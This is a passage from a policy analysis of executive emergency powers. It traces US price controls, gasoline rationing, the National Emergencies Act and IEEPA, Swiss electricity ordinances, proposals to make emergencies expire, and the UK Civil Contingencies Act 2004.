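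Because of the haste, officials had to settle basic questions after the freeze had begun. The hardest was whether workers could receive raises already agreed in contracts. The Council decided that they could not, and it applied the same rule to leases and sales contracts. It also had to decide what counted as a new product and how to treat goods with seasonal prices. Officials answered about a million inquiries and considered nearly 6,000 requests for exemptions and exceptions, granting five individual exemptions. A draft prepared in peacetime could have settled at least the question about contracts.

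Compliance was still high. Tax officials made more than 85,000 spot checks and found over 90 percent of businesses complying, and only eight cases had reached court by the end of the freeze. These are the administration's own figures, but nothing suggests that large numbers of companies ignored the order. The simple rules probably helped, as did the promise that they would last only 90 days.

The 90-day freeze in the 1972 file of draft measures almost certainly relied on this Act, so officials seem to have kept the order for later use.

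### The meat cutters' lawsuit

The Amalgamated Meat Cutters union had negotiated a 25-cent hourly raise with the large meat packers, due on September 6, 1971. When the freeze blocked it, the union sued, arguing that Congress had unconstitutionally given its lawmaking power to the president. A three-judge court heard the case on October 8, nearly eight weeks into the freeze, and refused to stop the order. The entire 1952 steel case, including the Supreme Court's ruling, took about eight weeks.

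In *Amalgamated Meat Cutters & Butcher Workmen v. Connally* (1971), Judge Leventhal explained that Congress may delegate broad power if it defines the task clearly enough for a court to tell whether the president has kept to it. The Act's text said little about its purpose, but a House committee report had described a three-month freeze to get "a handle on inflation", and Congress had passed similar controls in two earlier wars. Leventhal used this public record to decide that the order was what Congress had in mind. A judge reviewing a signed PEAD that relied on the president's own powers would have no committee report or debate to consult.

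The union also complained that Nixon had not declared an emergency. Leventhal thought this relevant but not decisive, partly because Congress might have feared that a formal declaration would make inflation worse.

He gave some weight to the short sunset. Because the power would lapse unless Congress renewed it, members could not approve the president's actions simply by staying silent. He also read two limits into the Act. Controls after the freeze had to be broadly fair, and officials had to develop standards that the public and the courts could check.

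Those limits mattered because the controls continued after the 90-day freeze. Looser rules followed, and Congress extended the Act at Nixon's request before letting it expire in 1974, according to Murphy's *Economic Stabilization Act 84 Stat. 799 (1970)* (1986). Nixon had opposed the power in 1970. By the time it expired, his administration was asking to keep mandatory controls on medical care and construction, according to his *Statement About the Termination of the Economic Stabilization Program* (1974).

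### The gasoline rationing plan

Arab oil producers stopped shipments to the United States in October 1973. That winter William Simon, the federal energy chief, ordered a three-month supply of gasoline ration coupons, although the administration had no legal authority to ration gasoline, as Time reported. The producers lifted the embargo in March 1974, before anyone had used a coupon.

Congress supplied the missing authority in the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, but the president had to write a rationing plan and get Congress to approve it before any shortage. The House voted 231 to 155 against an amendment that would have let a plan take effect unless either house objected, according to Voteview's *94th Congress > House > Vote 302*.

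The House version of the bill had given the president 180 days to submit a plan. The Federal Energy Administration published a first proposal, the *Proposed Gasoline and Diesel Fuel Rationing Contingency Plan* (1977), in April 1977. President Jimmy Carter sent Congress a final version on March 1, 1979, after more than 1,100 public comments, according to his *Standby Gasoline Rationing Plan Message to the Congress Transmitting the Plan* (1979).

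Members of both houses complained that the plan was unfair to some states. Carter sent an amendment on May 7 and replaced it the next day. The Senate approved the plan on May 9, but the House rejected it 246 to 159 on May 10, as Voteview's *96th Congress > House > Vote 128* (1979) shows.

Fairness between states was probably the main reason. People in some states drive much further than in others, so equal rations would have hurt them more, and Congress later required every state to bear the same degree of shortfall. The Energy Department's poor reputation probably also contributed. One of its officials told Time that "just saying we favor something can create votes against it."

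### The second attempt

That November Carter signed the Emergency Energy Conservation Act, *Public Law 96-102* (1979), which made a rationing plan easier to approve but set a strict condition for using it. A plan would take effect as a standby measure after 30 days unless Congress passed a joint resolution against it. The president could veto that resolution, so opponents might need a two-thirds vote in both houses to block a plan.

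To start rationing, the president generally had to find that supplies of gasoline and similar fuels were, or were likely to be, 20 percent below normal demand for at least 30 days. The shortage also had to threaten serious harm to the economy, health or safety, and be too severe for other measures to manage. The president could also ration fuel to meet obligations under an international energy agreement if the effects were comparable, and Congress could waive the required finding. Representative Richard Ottinger wanted a 15 percent threshold so that a president would not have to wait for a catastrophe. Most environmental leaders supported his amendment, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1979 Scorecard Vote* (1979), but the Act kept the threshold at 20 percent.

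The 20 percent threshold was very high. Iran had supplied only 4 to 5 percent of American oil before Carter banned imports from it in November 1979, so losing all of that oil would not by itself have come close to meeting the threshold.

The Department of Energy's *Standby Gasoline Rationing Plan* (1980) sets out the new plan. The department published a proposal in December 1979, received over 1,300 written comments and heard more than 200 speakers at six hearings. It changed the proposal in many respects and issued the final rules in June 1980.

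For each ration period, officials would estimate the national supply of gasoline and issue "ration rights" to match. They would set aside some of the rights for a national reserve and for farming, and divide the rest among the states according to past use. Each state would keep a reserve for hardship cases. Businesses would receive rights based on their past consumption, and other owners would receive the remainder based on how many vehicles they had. Drivers would hand over a right for each gallon they bought, and filling stations would need those used rights to get new supplies.

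People could also sell their ration rights. Because of this, *Gasoline Rationing Presentation Feasibility, Cost, and Schedule* (1980), an internal memorandum by the CFO Gasoline Rationing Task Force, called the coupons a new form of money and described rationing as in effect a programme for distributing income. That helps explain why members of Congress cared so much about the formula.

Public drafting affected who received priority. The list included newspaper distribution and rental vehicles as well as national security and agriculture, perhaps because organised industries had asked for their places. They had to ask in a public proceeding, where others could object, whereas the CIA had sought its 1956 exemption from compulsory labour in secret.

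More than four years passed between the 1975 Act and the final rules of June 1980. Carter submitted a plan only after three years, and work had to start again when the House rejected it. The last round of public comments and revisions accounted for only about six months of the delay. The final rules were just a framework, and the department expected to need several more months to work out the details before it could ration anything. The embargo of 1973–74 had lasted about five months, so a similar one might have been over before rationing began.

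Opponents in Congress tried to block the new gasoline-rationing plan in July 1980. The House Commerce Committee rejected their motion 22 to 20, a day before the deadline for Congress to stop the plan, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *House committee keeps gasoline-rationing bill alive* (1980). The plan almost certainly took effect as a standby measure, because little time remained and Carter could have vetoed a resolution against it. No president is known to have used it, and it is unclear when the authority behind it ended.

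The old ration coupons ended up at an Army depot in Pueblo, Colorado. Reason's *Viewpoint*, an opinion article, put their weight at 2,000 tons and reported that the paper had deteriorated and several million coupons were missing. Their portrait of George Washington was so similar to the one on the dollar bill that officials feared change machines would accept them. The government destroyed nearly all of them in 1984, according to Dusty Old Thing's *On The Brink of A Gas Crisis in 1974*, a page on a nostalgia website. The government had coupons in 1974 but no authority to ration, and by the time it had an approved plan, it would probably have needed to print new ones.

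### Switzerland's draft electricity ordinances

In the autumn of 2022 Switzerland faced a possible electricity shortage. It relies on imported power in winter, when its hydroelectric output falls, and Russia's war in Ukraine had disrupted the gas supplies that some of Switzerland's neighbours used to generate electricity. On November 23 the government, the Federal Council, published draft ordinances for a severe shortage. One of them, the *Ordonnance sur les restrictions et les interdictions d’utilisation de l’énergie électrique* (2022), set out restrictions and bans on electricity use. It cited a 2016 law on national supply as its authority and covered every consumer connected to the grid.

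Like PEADs, the drafts were nearly finished texts that the executive could adopt quickly, but anyone could read them and comment. The government deliberately shortened the consultation, which closed on December 12 after 19 days.

The Swiss government would begin with appeals to save electricity. If those failed, it could restrict or ban particular uses in stages. Most of the early restrictions concerned temperature settings. The Motor Report's *Switzerland considers electric-car bans during electricity shortages* lists cooler washing cycles and bans on leaf blowers and heated ski-lift seats. Another limit would have reduced video streaming to standard definition. Limits on electric car use were part of the strictest stage. Swissinfo reported that other drafts covered electricity quotas and, as a last resort, rotating power cuts, which the economy minister, Guy Parmelin, wanted to avoid "at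 any cost".

Enforcement would have been fairly light. According to the German text, *Verordnung über Beschränkungen und Verbote der Verwendung elektrischer Energie*, the electricity industry's association would monitor the effect on consumption, and the cantons would carry out spot checks. The government had already asked the association to prepare for a shortage, so grid companies and large users could plan for the measures in detail, which the agency that ran Nixon's freeze had no chance to do.

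After the drafts were published, newspapers abroad mistakenly reported that Switzerland was about to ban electric cars. The Swiss Times' *Swiss electric car ‘ban’ causes undue stress* (2022) explained that restrictions were possible but very unlikely. A common argument for keeping emergency drafts secret is that publishing them could lead to such headlines. In this case, the harm seems to have been small and easy to correct.

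A more serious weakness is that the published text might not have been final. The Swiss Federal Council (2022) told those it consulted that it would adapt the drafts to the circumstances before using them, and according to an explanatory report, the list of restrictions could grow. Citizens could see what the government had in mind but could not be certain what it would order. Some flexibility was unavoidable because nobody knew how large a shortage would be.

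The Swiss government later consulted on a more drastic draft, which would let the national grid company direct power plants, restrict exports and suspend electricity trading. Operators would receive compensation. Switzerland is not known to have put any of these drafts into force.

### Fuel plans during the 2026 war on Iran

The 2026 war on Iran revived discussion of fuel rationing in Britain. On September 28, LADbible's *Government confirms who gets first priority on fuel* (2026) reported that rationing and a 50 mph speed limit had been proposed, and that the government had confirmed who would get fuel first.

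## The National Emergencies Act and the powers a declaration unlocks

Many standby powers depend on an emergency declaration, which must now follow the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The power President Nixon used to freeze prices in 1971 did not require one.

### Four emergencies still in force

In January 1973 a special Senate committee began studying what would happen if the country ended the national emergency that President Truman had declared in 1950, during the Korean War. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), this was the only emergency that Congress knew to be active when it created the committee. The committee found three more: President Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of March 1933, which had never ended, and two that President Nixon had declared, one over a postal strike in March 1970 and another over currency and foreign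 trade on August 15, 1971. Nixon announced his price freeze the same day as the last of these, but the freeze did not depend on it.

The committee also counted at least 470 significant statutes that gave the executive emergency powers without a time limit, almost five times the attorney general's 1939 count, though the two counts may have used different definitions. In the foreword to the Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies' *A Brief History of Emergency Powers in the United States* (1974), the co-chairmen, Frank Church and Charles Mathias, wrote that the laws together conferred "enough authority to rule this country without reference to normal constitutional processes." Church later led the Senate inquiry that exposed the FBI's detention lists.

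Their main complaint was that nothing required the emergencies to end. Congress often delegated powers without an end date, and the statutes gave it no way to terminate the emergencies that activated those powers. In 1973, a president could still have used a power meant for the Korean War under a proclamation more than twenty years old.

### How the 1976 Act works

President Gerald Ford signed the Act on September 14, 1976. Two years later, it ended the powers based on the four old emergencies. The delay presumably gave agencies time to ask for permanent laws to replace any powers they still needed.

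The *National Emergencies Act* (1976) requires a president who declares a new emergency to send the proclamation to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register. He must also name the provisions of law that he or his officials intend to use, either in the declaration or in a later published order. Until he does, the declaration gives him no statutory emergency powers. He can add more statutes as the emergency goes on, and he must report its cost to Congress every six months.

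The Act does not define a national emergency. A Senate amendment made clear that the Act gave the president no new authority to declare one, so only the individual statutes can set a test for how serious the situation must be.

An emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice of continuation during the preceding 90 days. In practice, this limit is very weak. George W. Bush declared an emergency three days after the September 11 attacks, and every president since has extended it, as the law professor Michael McConnell points out in City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five*. The oldest emergency still in force, over Iran, has lasted 47 years.

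The president can end an emergency by proclamation, and Congress can end it by joint resolution. Under the Act, a committee has 15 days to report the resolution and the full chamber then has three days to vote, after which the other chamber follows the same timetable. If both pass the same text, the resolution can get through Congress in about five weeks, even if a committee chairman or a minority of senators wants to block it.

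The Act also requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote on whether an emergency should continue. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which Church then chaired, did this twice in 1980 for the Iran emergency. The Congressional Research Service found no later public record of Congress or its committees discussing whether to end an ongoing emergency until 2005. Congress has come to treat the review as optional. The House can also use its own rules to suspend the fast-track procedure, and did so for particular emergencies in 2019 and 2021.

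The threat of a vote may still influence a president. In October 2005 Representative George Miller introduced a resolution to end an emergency that Bush had declared after Hurricane Katrina. Bush revoked the proclamation two weeks later, just before Miller could try to force the resolution out of committee. The timing could be a coincidence, but the revocation spared Bush a debate.

### *Chadha* and the border wall votes

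The 1976 Act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and never goes to the president. This was a form of "legislative veto", which Congress had written into dozens of laws so that it could take back delegated power without passing a new law.

The Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha* (1983). The House had voted to deport a former student after immigration officials had allowed him to stay. The Court held that when Congress changes someone's legal rights or duties, it must follow the Constitution's procedure for making law. Both chambers must pass the measure, and the president must have the chance to sign or veto it. A concurrent resolution ending an emergency does not meet this standard because it passes both chambers but does not go to the president.

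In 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, so a president can now keep an emergency going with the support of just over a third of one chamber. Before *Chadha*, a president needed a majority in at least one chamber.

Mathias, who sponsored the change, argued that it made little practical difference, because a president and a congressional majority who disagreed would reach the same impasse under either procedure. That seems wrong, because under the original law, which he had helped to write, the majority could have ended the emergency despite the president's objection.

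On February 15, 2019, President Trump declared an emergency at the southern border to use military construction money for a border wall. Majorities in both chambers voted twice that year to end the emergency, but Congress could no longer end one by simple majority over the president's veto.

| | First resolution | Second resolution |
|---|---|---|
| House vote | 245–182, February 26 | 236–174, September 27 |
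| Senate vote | 59–41, March 14 | 54–41, September 25 |
| Veto | March 15 | October 15 |
| Attempt to override | House, 248–181, March 26 | Senate, 53–36, October 17 |
| Votes needed to override | 286 | 60 |

Under the 1976 text, the emergency would have ended on March 14, less than a month after Trump declared it. Instead it continued, even though the second resolution passed a Republican-controlled Senate with Republican votes.

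By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and only one had become law. President Joe Biden signed that resolution, which ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023. Congress had therefore never ended an emergency over a president's veto.

Under the Act, ending an emergency does not undo actions already taken or cancel rights and penalties that have already arisen. If Congress had overridden the veto of the first resolution in 2019, contracts that officials had already signed for the wall would probably have stood.

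### What a declaration unlocks

A declaration can now unlock special powers in more than 130 statutory provisions, according to the Brennan Center's October 2026 report on executive power, which Somin (2026) quotes at length in *New Brennan Center Report on Curbing Executive Power*. A Senate committee counted 470 in the 1970s, but it seems to have counted emergency laws more broadly, so the two figures don't show that the number has fallen.

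The Brennan Center's earlier guide, *President Has Extraordinary Authority Under Emergency Declarations That Have Gone Unchecked* (2018), listed 136 powers. The president could activate 96 of them with a signature alone, 13 required Congress to declare the emergency, and the other 27 had further conditions. Some of the powers were trivial, such as one that let Coast Guard officials act as notaries, but another let the president suspend a ban on testing chemical and biological weapons on people without their knowledge. Many had apparently never been used, while six had been used more than ten times.

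### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

Presidents use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) more than any other emergency law, often several times a year and mostly to impose sanctions.

It has a narrower trigger than the National Emergencies Act. The president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to U.S. national security, foreign policy or the economy, and the threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad. He can then regulate, block or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. For example, he can freeze a foreign official's bank account or ban trade with a hostile government. Americans can also lose access to their money if the government decides a foreign target has an interest in it.

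The words "unusual and extraordinary" have not restrained presidents much. A threat that has lasted 47 years may be serious, but it is hardly unusual. Congress deserves much of the blame, because it could have turned the oldest sanctions programmes into ordinary laws at any time.

On April 2, 2025, Trump put IEEPA to a new use, declaring trade deficits an emergency and imposing tariffs on imports from most of the world. IEEPA does not mention tariffs, but the government argued that the power to regulate imports includes the power to tax them. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026. EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) notes that the ruling left the president's sanctions powers intact.

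The decision limits emergency power, but it came almost eleven months after the order, while the steel companies got their ruling in less than eight weeks. Because the Court ruled only on what the statute allows, a president can still declare a doubtful emergency under IEEPA as long as he uses the declaration for something the Act permits.

### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, on which at least one PEAD relies, grants several powers over communications with different triggers. People often describe it as a single power that any emergency unlocks. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), for example, lists the powers together as available in "wartime" or a "national emergency," without distinguishing their triggers as the U.S. Code does.

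| Power | Trigger | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Give defence messages priority on telephone and other networks | A war in which the United States is engaged | With the war |
| Close radio stations or put them under government control | The president proclaims a war, a threat of war, a public peril, a disaster or another national emergency, or acts to preserve neutrality | When the president chooses |
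| Close wire facilities or put them under government control | The president proclaims a war or a threat of war involving the United States | Within six months of the end of the war or threat, or earlier if Congress sets a date by concurrent resolution |

The difference goes back to the Second World War. In June 1941, about three weeks after Roosevelt proclaimed an unlimited national emergency, the Justice Department (1941) advised that such a proclamation let him close any radio station or hand it to a government department. He had no similar power over telephones and telegraphs. Congress added one in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, but it applied only in war or under a threat of war. A U.S. Congress report on the bill noted that the president had held power over both wire and radio during the First World War, but that this power had expired.

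It is unclear how these triggers apply to the internet. Some people have read the section as an internet "kill switch", according to Gigafact's *Does president have broad powers over communications networks during wars and emergencies*, and Senator Rand Paul and members of both parties have proposed amending it. Fibre and cable networks appear to be wire facilities, so a president would need a war or a threat of one to close them. Mobile phone masts and satellite links use radio, so a president could argue that an ordinary national emergency lets him shut down mobile internet, although he would also have to find that national security or defence required it. Mobile internet may therefore be legally easier to shut down than fibre and cable, even though it may matter more now that so many people connect only by phone.

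The "threat of war" requirement is also a weak limit. The section doesn't specify how near or large the threat must be, and the 2026 war on Iran would probably have met this requirement.

Congress's power to end control of wires by concurrent resolution has the same defect as the old clause in the National Emergencies Act. Nobody has tested it in court, but after *Chadha* it is probably unenforceable, which would leave the six-month limit as the only firm end date.

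The government must pay for using or controlling a facility, and an owner who thinks the payment is too low receives 75 percent of it and can sue for more. The section does not explicitly require payment to the owner of a station that the government only closes. Someone who wilfully disobeys an order can go to prison for a year, or for up to twenty years if the aim was to harm the United States or help a foreign country. A company faces a fine of only $5,000, so the threat of prison for its managers would be a much stronger deterrent.

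### Emergencies in 2025 and 2026

By McConnell's count, Trump had declared about 20 national emergencies in just over five years in office by September 2026, a much higher annual rate than any earlier president's. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he declared emergencies over the southern border and the energy supply. The Brennan Center counted 51 active emergencies in the autumn of 2026, including those he had inherited and renewed.

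The number of declarations alone is weak evidence of abuse, because many support routine sanctions. McConnell makes a better argument by comparing whether presidents asked Congress for new powers. After September 11, Bush declared an emergency but asked Congress to authorise his wars and expanded surveillance. City Journal reports that Trump has not asked Congress for new powers in any major area except taxing and spending.

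### The draft order on the 2026 elections

In February 2026, activists who supported Trump were circulating a 17-page draft executive order that would have declared a national emergency over voting, as Arnsdorf revealed in the Washington Post report *Trump, seeking executive power over elections, is urged to declare emergency*. The order's stated grounds were that China had interfered in the 2020 election. ABC News' *Pro-Trump attorneys push executive order that would give Trump sweeping power* (2026) found no evidence of that interference, and reported that the order would have banned postal ballots and required voter identification and hand counting. Voters would also have had to register again, with proof of citizenship.

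Like a PEAD, this emergency order was drafted in advance, but private citizens wrote it, and the public could read a version months before the election. Peter Ticktin, a Florida lawyer and old friend of Trump's, gave a copy to a news site that covers voting law. Democracy Docket's *Read a draft of the emergency executive order for Trump* found that the draft cited a nonexistent section of an earlier executive order, a mistake the Office of Legal Counsel would presumably have caught.

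The activists said they were coordinating with the White House, and ABC News' sources said Trump had reviewed the draft. Trump said he had "never heard about it", and PBS's *Trump says he's not mulling a draft executive order to seize control* reported that he denied considering it. But Lawfare pointed out that he had also promised an executive order based on an "irrefutable" legal argument about voting rules. It is unclear how close he came to signing anything.

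The legal case for the order was very weak. Ticktin accepted that the states normally run elections and that the president has no power over how they do it, but he thought foreign interference changed this. But the National Emergencies Act requires a president to name a statute that gives him the power he wants, and no emergency statute lets him rewrite voting rules. Trump's 2018 executive order, the one with the missing section, had already declared an emergency over foreign interference in elections. It relied on IEEPA, which let him punish foreigners who interfered but gave him no say over how Americans voted.

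The libertarian Cato Institute predicted that the order would not work. Herman (2026) reached the same conclusion for the liberal Center for American Progress in *Despite President Trump's Claims of Foreign Election Interference*. In October, Morales-Doyle (2026) added in *Trump Can't Use Emergency Powers to Interfere with Elections* that no emergency power lets a president seize voting machines or send troops to polling places.

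A weak legal case would not have prevented Trump from signing the order, and a few days of confusion before an election can do damage that a later court ruling can't repair. Ticktin was still urging a declaration in July (Moore, *Peter Ticktin urges Trump to declare election emergency*, 2026). By early September, Democrats and voting groups were preparing to sue immediately if Trump declared an emergency (Roll Call, *Top Dems, voting groups gear up for potential midterm 'emergency'*, 2026). But the idea had mostly failed to excite Trump's supporters online, according to Open Measures' *Election Denialists Want Trump to Declare a 'National Emergency' During Midterms*.

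Trump is not known to have declared an emergency over the November election. The Brennan Center's count of active emergencies, 51 in the October 22 report, was unchanged on November 5, two days after the vote.

### Making emergencies expire

Most reform proposals would end an emergency unless Congress votes to continue it. At present, Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to end one.

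The Brennan Center recommended this in October 2026 in *Seven Solutions to Rein In Abuses of Executive Power* (Weiser, 2026). The law professor Ilya Somin proposed a stricter version in November in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026). He considers the Brennan Center well to his left but agrees with most of its recommendations on executive power.

| | Current law | Brennan Center | Somin |
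|---|---|---|---|
| How long a declaration lasts by itself | One year | 30 days | 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress is in session |
| What extends it | A notice from the president | A vote of Congress, for one year at a time | New legislation |
| Actions under IEEPA | Same as other emergencies | Further amendments to IEEPA | 30 to 60 days unless Congress extends them, and courts could examine whether the threat is real |

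Under the Brennan Center's rule, the 2019 border emergency would have expired on March 17 unless both chambers had approved it. By then both had voted to end it. Congress would have stopped the emergency by declining to act, leaving Trump nothing to veto. The rule would restore most of what Congress lost in *Chadha*. It would be constitutional, because a time limit in a law that a president has signed is an ordinary sunset. It would also go further than the 1976 Act, because either chamber could end an emergency by refusing to extend it.

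One objection is that emergencies require speed, and a large assembly is slow. McConnell quotes Alexander Hamilton's argument that a single executive can act with "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch". But the president would keep all his powers for the first days or weeks, when speed matters most. The objection is much stronger for the catastrophe that the PEAD planners imagined, in which more than 30 days might pass before Congress could meet. A reform could pause the deadline until Congress can assemble, though someone would have to decide when it could.

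Sanctions are a harder problem. Many of the 51 emergencies support sanctions that both parties favour, and Congress would have to renew each of those emergencies every year. Congress could miss a renewal because of a crowded calendar or an unrelated dispute, accidentally ending sanctions on a hostile government. The chance of that would give the government a reason to wait instead of negotiating. Congress could avoid this by putting long-running sanctions into permanent law, as the Brennan Center suggests for any problem that lasts for generations, but that would be a lot of work and Congress has shown little interest so far.

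Congress might also approve whatever a president asks for. It has mostly ignored the six-month reviews it required of itself in 1976. McConnell notes that after September 11 it passed the USA Patriot Act and two authorisations for war by overwhelming majorities. An approval vote would put the president in Justice Jackson's strongest category of presidential power, so a careless vote could leave the public worse off than no vote. But a yearly vote would at least make members answer for the emergency, and they could attach conditions to their approval.

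Making emergency declarations expire would do little to prevent a brief abuse, because thirty days, or even ten, is long enough to disrupt an election. A president could also try to declare the same emergency again as soon as it lapsed, so a reform would need to forbid that.

Courts matter more than deadlines for abuses that are over in days. Somin and Joshua Braver argue in a chapter that reform needs both new legislation and judges who do not defer to the president, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026). Somin would let judges decide whether a threat is unusual and extraordinary before they uphold sanctions. Judges may be reluctant to do this when the evidence is secret intelligence. Trade deficits would have been much easier to assess, because the country had run them for decades and the figures were public.

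Automatic expiry has support in both parties. Senator Mike Lee, a Republican, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, backed a bill in 2023 to require congressional approval, and committees in both chambers passed versions of the reform by large margins in 2024. None has become law. A president can veto a limit on emergency powers, just as he can veto a resolution ending an emergency, so reformers need either two-thirds of both chambers or a president willing to give up power. They might do best with a bill that takes effect only after the next presidential election, because neither party could be sure when voting whose powers it was limiting.

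## The United Kingdom's Civil Contingencies Act 2004

The United Kingdom already has a rule much like the one American reformers want. Under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, emergency regulations lapse within days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them. No government has ever made such regulations, and people disagree about whether that counts as a success.

### Strikes and the Second World War

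The 2004 Act replaced the Emergency Powers Act 1920. A railway strike in 1919 had shown how easily the country could run short of necessities, at a time when the government's emergency powers still came from wartime laws. Governments used the 1920 Act twelve times, last in 1974, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy (2020). Between the wars they used it mainly against strikes. In 1964 Parliament widened the grounds for using it from deliberate action to "events", which could include a natural disaster. The amending law, reproduced in Legislationline's *Emergency Powers Act of United Kingdom (1964)* (1964), also made permanent a wartime rule that let troops do urgent civilian work.

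Officials had a separate bill ready for war. Parliament passed it in a single day, August 24, 1939, as the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act. The Act let ministers issue Defence Regulations without a new Act each time. According to Mason's *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* (2026), a paper for the University of Exeter, they had made 377 by the end of the war. The subjects ranged from the price of bacon in Northern Ireland to the death penalty for looting.

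A legislature can therefore pass a prepared bill very quickly if it can meet and most members expect a war. The government had a large majority in 1939, and the Labour opposition supported the bill. But members had only a day to examine the text, and much of the substance came later, in the regulations.

Departments also had a War Book, a set of manuals with checklists, staff lists and step-by-step instructions for tasks such as evacuation and rationing. Its planners assumed that officials who had never seen it could follow it when war came. Ronald Wells, a Home Office civil servant who helped prepare it, wrote that this theory "proved to be fallacious." Any secret draft has the same risk, because the people who must carry it out may be reading it for the first time.

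### What Part 2 allows

The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* defines an emergency, which the American National Emergencies Act does not. An emergency can be an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the United Kingdom or one of its regions. It can also be war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths, illness, homelessness, and disruption to transport or to supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel.

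Before making regulations, a minister must be satisfied that an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur, and that new regulations are urgently needed to deal with it. Each regulation must also be appropriate and in proportion to the problem. Officials call these tests the "triple lock". The minister must declare in writing that the regulations meet them and are compatible with human rights law, but nobody outside the government has to agree first.

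The monarch formally makes the regulations, on ministers' advice. If arranging that would cause serious delay, the prime minister or another senior minister can make them alone. The regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament could do.

| Subject | What regulations may do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Requisition, confiscate or destroy it, with or without compensation | Proportion and human rights |
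| Movement | Ban travel and gatherings, or make people leave or go to a place | Proportion and human rights |
| Work | Require people to carry out tasks, with or without pay | No military service and no ban on strikes |
| Existing law | Suspend or change Acts of Parliament | No change to Part 2 itself or to the Human Rights Act |
| Crime | Punish people who disobey or obstruct the regulations | At most three months in prison, and no change to criminal procedure |

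The clause on work is broad enough to cover some compulsory labour, which the American draft proclamation of 1956 also covered. Part 2 does not mention detention without trial. Mason thinks internment would need a separate law, and the main obstacle to introducing it by regulation is probably the human rights requirement.

Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses have approved them. Either House can therefore end them by withholding its approval, which matters because a government usually controls the House of Commons but often lacks a majority in the House of Lords. The two Houses can also cancel or amend the regulations, whereas they can normally only accept or reject a minister's regulations as a whole. If Parliament is not sitting, it must generally return within five days.

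Even approved regulations lapse after 30 days. Ministers can replace them, but the new ones need another vote.

Part 2 of the Act has some gaps. It does not stop ministers from making the same regulations again after a House has refused to approve them. Its rules on recalling Parliament cover adjournments and the breaks between sessions, but not general election campaigns, when there is no House of Commons to vote.

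The regulations count as subordinate legislation under the Human Rights Act, even if they change an Act of Parliament. Courts can therefore strike them down for breaching human rights, a power they do not have over Acts.

### Why ministers have relied on other laws

In July 2026, the Cabinet Office's call for views, *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027*, confirmed that the government had still never used Part 2. Official guidance treats the power as a last resort for a catastrophe. Its examples are a major natural disaster and an industrial accident on the scale of Chernobyl, according to the Institute for Government's *Government emergency powers and coronavirus*.

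For lesser crises, ministers first use laws written for a particular sector. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act Post-Implementation Review 2022* (2022) gives disruption to energy and water supplies as examples. Parliament has already examined those laws, and the people who must follow them know what they require. This policy probably explains why ministers did not use Part 2 during fuel shortages. In floods, local emergency services and councils do much of the work, and Part 1 of the Act already requires them to plan and cooperate, so ministers may have had little need for new rules.

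The decision not to use Part 2 is hardest to explain in the case of the COVID-19 pandemic. The government says it carefully considered using Part 2, but it imposed lockdowns under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 and had Parliament pass the Coronavirus Act 2020 for other measures.

One minister told Parliament that the pandemic did not count as an emergency under the Act because the government had known about it far enough in advance. The UK Police Law Blog, which quotes him, disagrees. The text of the Act supports the blog, because the definition includes an emergency that is "about to occur" and does not require it to be unexpected. The minister had a better point about urgency, since a government with time to pass a new law may not urgently need regulations.

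Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, gave a UK Parliament committee a different reason. He said ministers can use the Act only if no other statutory power exists. His reading seems a little too strict. Under section 21, new regulations can be necessary despite an existing power if using that power risks serious delay, or if the power "might be insufficiently effective". In the early weeks of a new disease, a minister could probably have met that test for at least some measures.

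The government also said that people could have challenged its use of the Act in court, but they could challenge the lockdown regulations under the 1984 Act too.

In the Law Gazette, the constitutional scholars Andrew Blick and Clive Walker pointed out a more technical obstacle. Ministers wanted to allow video links in criminal trials, and Part 2 bars changes to criminal procedure. But ministers never mentioned this in the parliamentary debates, and they could have dealt with the courts in a separate law.

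Walker suggested a political explanation in 2014, which Mason summarises. Politicians dislike admitting that a crisis may be beyond their control and are reluctant to accept the scrutiny that comes with the Act. Ministers' choices in 2020 fit this explanation well, but they would also fit an honest preference for laws that officials already knew how to use.

### Do the strict conditions work?

The 2022 review calls the conditions "deliberately stringent" and credits them with preventing misuse. The public seems broadly content with them. In the government's 2021 consultation, 77 percent of those who answered a question about the triple lock opposed changing it.

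Ministers have never used Part 2, so the absence of misuse is little evidence that its safeguards would work. During the pandemic, ministers restricted the daily lives of the whole population under other laws, and so avoided those safeguards. The Lords Constitution Committee reported in June 2021 that most of the new laws, including the most far-reaching, were regulations, often made without Parliament's prior approval. Part 2's strict conditions do little to prevent abuse if ministers can choose a law with looser ones.

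In a debate on that report, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Covid-19 and the Use and Scrutiny of Emergency Powers (Constitution Committee Report)* (2022), a member of the committee said that either Part 2 or a specific lockdown power in the Coronavirus Act could have brought more scrutiny and legal clarity.

Critics could conclude that the safeguards make Part 2 useless, because ministers will always avoid them. The 30-day limit would have been a burden in a long pandemic, because two years of restrictions would have required about 24 rounds of regulations, each with a vote in both Houses.

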